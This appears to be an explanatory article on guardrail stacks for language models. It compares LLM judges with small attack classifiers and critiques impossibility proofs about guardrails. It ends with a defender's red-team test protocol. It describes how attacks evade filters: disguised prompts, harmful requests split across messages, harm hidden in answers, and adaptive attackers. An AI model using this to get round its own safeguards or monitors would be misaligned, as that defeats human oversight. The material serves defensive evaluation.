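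Their judge is an ordinary language model with detailed instructions. It separates the core request from the story around it, assigns a category and a level of harm, and critiques its draft. It then outputs a verdict with a confidence rating of low, medium or high. The system converts the verdict and rating into a score from 0 (a confident "safe") to 1 (a confident "attack"), so an operator can still set a threshold.

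The test set had 770 benign prompts from real chatbot traffic and 159 malicious prompts written by an automated attacker. Le and colleagues deliberately included benign instructions that resemble attacks. The miss and false alarm rates below follow from the precision and recall they report.

| Check | Delay | Miss rate | False alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 0.04 s | 84.3% | 4.8% | 0.226 |
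| ProtectAI's detector | 0.04 s | 60.4% | 17.3% | 0.355 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 1.00 s | 45.9% | 9.6% | 0.539 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.53 s | 26.4% | 1.9% | 0.804 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as judge | 1.52 s | 13.2% | 3.9% | 0.844 |
| Gemini 3 Flash as judge | 2.02 s | 8.2% | 4.8% | 0.854 |
| GPT-5.1 as judge | 4.04 s | 21.4% | 0.4% | 0.871 |

The judges missed far fewer attacks than the small classifiers, but they took much longer. The delays are only roughly comparable, because the small classifiers and Qwen3Guard ran on a laptop chip. GPT-5.1 had the best F1 in the study but missed more than twice as many attacks as Gemini 3 Flash, so an operator who chose by F1 would not get the judge with the fewest misses.

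Several things favour the judges in this comparison. Le and colleagues wrote the judge's instructions and chose the kinds of attack in the test, so the instructions cover much of what the test contains. The automated attacker refined its prompts against the chatbots, not the judges. The result for Amazon's filter is probably a mistake. The reported figures imply that it flagged 767 of the 770 benign prompts but only 59 of the 159 malicious ones, perhaps because someone recorded its verdicts the wrong way round. Reversing them would raise its F1 from 0.12 to 0.76.

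Combining several judges helped little. Le and colleagues formed every group of two, three or four from five judges and took a weighted average of each group's scores. They chose the weights on four-fifths of the data and tested on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had served as the test set. They compared each group with the best smaller group inside it.

| Size of group | Groups tested | Groups that improved | Best F1 |
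|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 5 | – | 0.880 |
| Two judges | 10 | 4 | 0.896 |
| Three judges | 10 | 2 | 0.901 |
| Four judges | 5 | 0 | 0.899 |

The best group of three judges gained only 0.021 over the best single judge, and that gain is probably overstated because the group was picked as the best of ten on the same data. The slowest judge in the group took 5.9 seconds, too long for most live services. Le and colleagues instead suggest using a pair of judges to label data offline. Some of the losses may come from fitting the weights to noise, since each fit used only about 127 malicious prompts.

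Adding a weak judge sometimes helped more than adding a strong one. Adding Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to GPT-5.1 raised F1 slightly, while adding the more accurate Gemini 3 Flash lowered it. Such exceptions would be expected from Littlewood and Strigini's argument for choosing members with different strengths. None of the groups combined a judge with a small classifier, so the study doesn't measure what a judge adds to a set of category-specific classifiers. Yang's results give more reason to combine different kinds of check, because fixed rules and a judge missed different actions.

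### Checking answers and whole conversations

A disguised prompt can give an input check little to recognise, but a useful harmful answer usually has to contain the harmful information. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, note that output checks may be easier to design because they receive both the prompt and the answer. Seeing both can also reduce false alarms, as it did for WildGuard.

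Output checks help less when the harm is hard to recognise in the answer itself. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. A check could process the whole plan and still miss the discrimination.

Checking the whole conversation can catch a harmful request split into parts that look harmless separately. Le and colleagues' judge does this, but they did not measure how much the earlier messages helped. The amount of computation can grow quickly. If a judge reprocesses the whole conversation after each of ten equally long messages, it processes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 messages instead of 10. An operator can reduce this by storing earlier computations or running the full check only after a suspicious message.

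### Limiting the damage

Some malicious inputs will get past even a good stack, so an operator also has to limit the damage a breach can do. A breach of a simple chatbot usually produces only harmful text, but Le and colleagues point out that a breach of an agent with access to tools can lead to unauthorised actions or leaked data. If an agent can read a customer database but can't delete records or send data outside the company, an attacker who gets past every classifier still can't make it do either.

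Such restrictions don't depend on recognising an attack, so they work equally well against familiar and unfamiliar ones. But they make the agent less useful, and they can't take back dangerous information once a chatbot has given it out. For that information, the service has to rely more on blocking requests and noticing repeated attempts by the same account.

### Vassilev's proof

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), claims to have proved that no finite set of guardrails can be complete. Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026) appeared in IEEE Security & Privacy in May, and a preprint of the same title (2025) gives the full argument. The argument adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every mathematical truth.

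The preprint begins with an ideal AI system with unlimited computing power that accepts prompts of any length. A policy divides the prompts into acceptable and unacceptable. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because anyone can make one longer by adding harmless text. Vassilev models guardrails as a "checker" that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify.

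The proof concerns a statement about an unacceptable prompt x and a number n:

T = "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits"

T must be true for some unacceptable prompts. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so they can't output every prompt in an infinite set.

A program could search through every unacceptable prompt and every possible proof until the checker accepts a proof of T for some x, and then output that x. Its length is a constant plus the roughly log₂ n bits needed to write down n. If the constant is 1,000 bits and n is a million, the program has about 1,020 bits. If it found a proof, it would output a prompt that, according to the proof, no program of a million bits or fewer can output. Because this is a contradiction, the checker can never accept a proof of T, although T is true for infinitely many prompts.

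Vassilev's proof doesn't establish the conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, because T concerns the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. For example, a simple classifier might immediately flag a long random string followed by an openly harmful request, even though no checker could prove that the string has no short description. The preprint even draws x from the prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks".

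The argument about T applies even to a guardrail that blocks every prompt, so it can't show that every guardrail lets something through. A proof of that would need to assume at least that the guardrail accepts ordinary prompts, and this one doesn't. Classifiers also don't need proofs, since they flag whatever scores above a threshold, sometimes wrongly.

A second theorem covers real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. The number of prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the malicious ones would in principle be a perfect guardrail. Nobody could compile that list, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 100 tokens. Vassilev likewise argues that the Earth lacks the resources to test every prompt. For real systems, this practical limit is a stronger reason to expect gaps than the theorem.

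Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, builds on Vassilev's work. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Hasan proves that once n is large enough, no fixed, sound proof system can establish both that x complies with a policy and that K(x) > n. He concludes that no such system can certify all complex compliant cases.

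That conclusion goes further than the theorem. Suppose a policy requires only that a text have an even number of characters. Anyone can check compliance by counting the characters, however complex the text is. The combined statement still becomes unprovable for large n, but only because of its claim about complexity.

### Other impossibility results

Some impossibility proofs do concern safety itself, but they assume a setting quite different from a stack of classifiers. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that must decide from a program's code whether to let it run. A program that tries to solve a puzzle and performs a forbidden action only if it succeeds is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A gatekeeper that could certify every safe program could therefore determine which computations never finish, and Alan Turing showed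 in 1936 that no general method can do this.

Watching a program run for long enough will reveal any forbidden action it takes, but a finite run without one doesn't prove that the program is safe. Whether a program takes a forbidden action within a set time limit is decidable, though for some programs a checker that is always right needs essentially the whole time limit to decide. Pérez-Acle also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the problem arises from deliberately constructed programs rather than typical ones.

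Despite this result, a gatekeeper can block every harmful program by rejecting any program it can't certify as safe, but it will then reject some safe programs too. The result applies most directly to guardrails for agents that write and run code, and much less to classifiers for chat messages.

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study a defence that rewrites prompts before they reach the main model. They prove that it can't have all three of these properties:

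- It is continuous, so similar prompts have similar rewrites.
- It leaves safe prompts unchanged.
- It makes every prompt strictly safe.

To illustrate the argument, suppose prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1, where each prompt's position is its harm score and everything below 0.5 is safe. The defence must leave safe prompts such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, which is not below the threshold. A stronger theorem shows that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe, provided that the harm score rises faster near the threshold than the rewriting can lower it.

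A classifier that blocks prompts isn't continuous, because it can allow one prompt and block a very similar one. Bhatt and colleagues state that their theorems don't cover discrete classifiers, ensembles, output checks or human review. Their result therefore limits one kind of rewriting but doesn't apply to a stack with a veto rule.

Ball and colleagues come closest to a limit on real filters, because they require the filter to accept ordinary prompts with high probability. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they prove that some language models have harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from harmless ones. The model has enough computing power to uncover a hidden instruction that the filter can't uncover in time. They also prove that an output check can fail even with more computing power than the main model, if the harm is hidden well enough in the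 answer.

The theorem shows that no filtering method can work for every possible model, but it doesn't show that any particular commercial model has prompts that filters can't catch. The proof uses models constructed for the purpose, and the paper acknowledges that such models may behave in a contrived way. The theorem also covers only filters without access to the main model's internals, so it doesn't directly rule out probes that use the model's own activity.

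### Existence and effort

Any classifier with a miss rate above zero passes some malicious inputs, but the effort needed to find one matters more for security. If each attempt costs an attacker c and succeeds with probability q, the average cost of a success is c / q. At 10 cents an attempt, a success costs $10 if q is 1% and $20,000 if q is one in 200,000. An unblocked input exists in both cases, but only the $10 one is affordable for almost anyone.

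The formula may overstate how hard the attacker's task is. An adaptive adversary learns from failed attempts, so q can rise during an attack. Someone who finds a method that works on 100 requests also needs only a hundredth of the search effort for each. The method may also work on another company's service if that service has the same weakness.

Vassilev's practical proposal is about this effort. NIST's announcement of the proof in June 2026 lists three parts:

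- Testers constantly search for prompts that defeat the guardrails.
- Developers update the guardrails against each new discovery.
- Operators prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

The aim is to make finding a new method require more resources than attackers have. That is sensible whether or not the proof supports Vassilev's stronger conclusion, and he stresses that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find such a method. But NIST offers no measurements of how much the three parts increase the resources an attacker needs. As with HASTE, updating against discovered prompts may also cover little beyond the prompts that testers found.

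Companies can make such testing routine. In Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password manager company 1Password, recommends running a set of attacks automatically whenever a developer changes a model, its instructions or an agent's configuration. Rerunning a fixed set can show that an update has reopened an old gap, but finding new gaps takes people or programs that keep devising new attacks.

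### A test protocol for defenders

A team can test both the known and the unknown parts of a stack's coverage with five measurements:

1. Withhold whole categories. To test for unfamiliar weapons requests, remove the weapons specialist and delete weapons prompts from every other member's training data. Closely related topics have to go as well. Then repeat the test with a whole data set withheld, since a new source changes the style and labelling too. If the classifiers start from an existing guard model that may already know the category, add attacks that appeared after that model's training.

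2. Give every member the same inputs. Run each labelled malicious input through all the classifiers, even after one has flagged it, and save the scores as well as the verdicts. The team can then count joint misses in each category and try other thresholds or combination rules without repeating the test. Judges should process each input several times, because Le and colleagues found that their verdicts could vary even with randomness turned down to zero.

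3. Run a control without defences. Send the same inputs to the unprotected main model, in an isolated environment, and record which ones draw a harmful answer. Blocking a prompt that would have failed anyway doesn't lower the breach rate.

4. Attack the assembled stack. Adversaries should adapt to all the safeguards together, because separate tests gave Alotaibi and Ahmed too low a breach rate for most of their stacks. Use at least two different adversaries and give each the same number of attempts against every version. If 300 independent attempts produce no breach, the true rate could still be about 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 5%.

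5. Measure false alarms on benign traffic. Take a random sample of prompts from the service's own users, and test separately on harmless requests that resemble attacks. Le and colleagues put both kinds into one benign set, so their false alarm rates don't show what ordinary users would experience. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is below 0.1%, a team needs about 3,000 randomly chosen benign prompts without a single false alarm.
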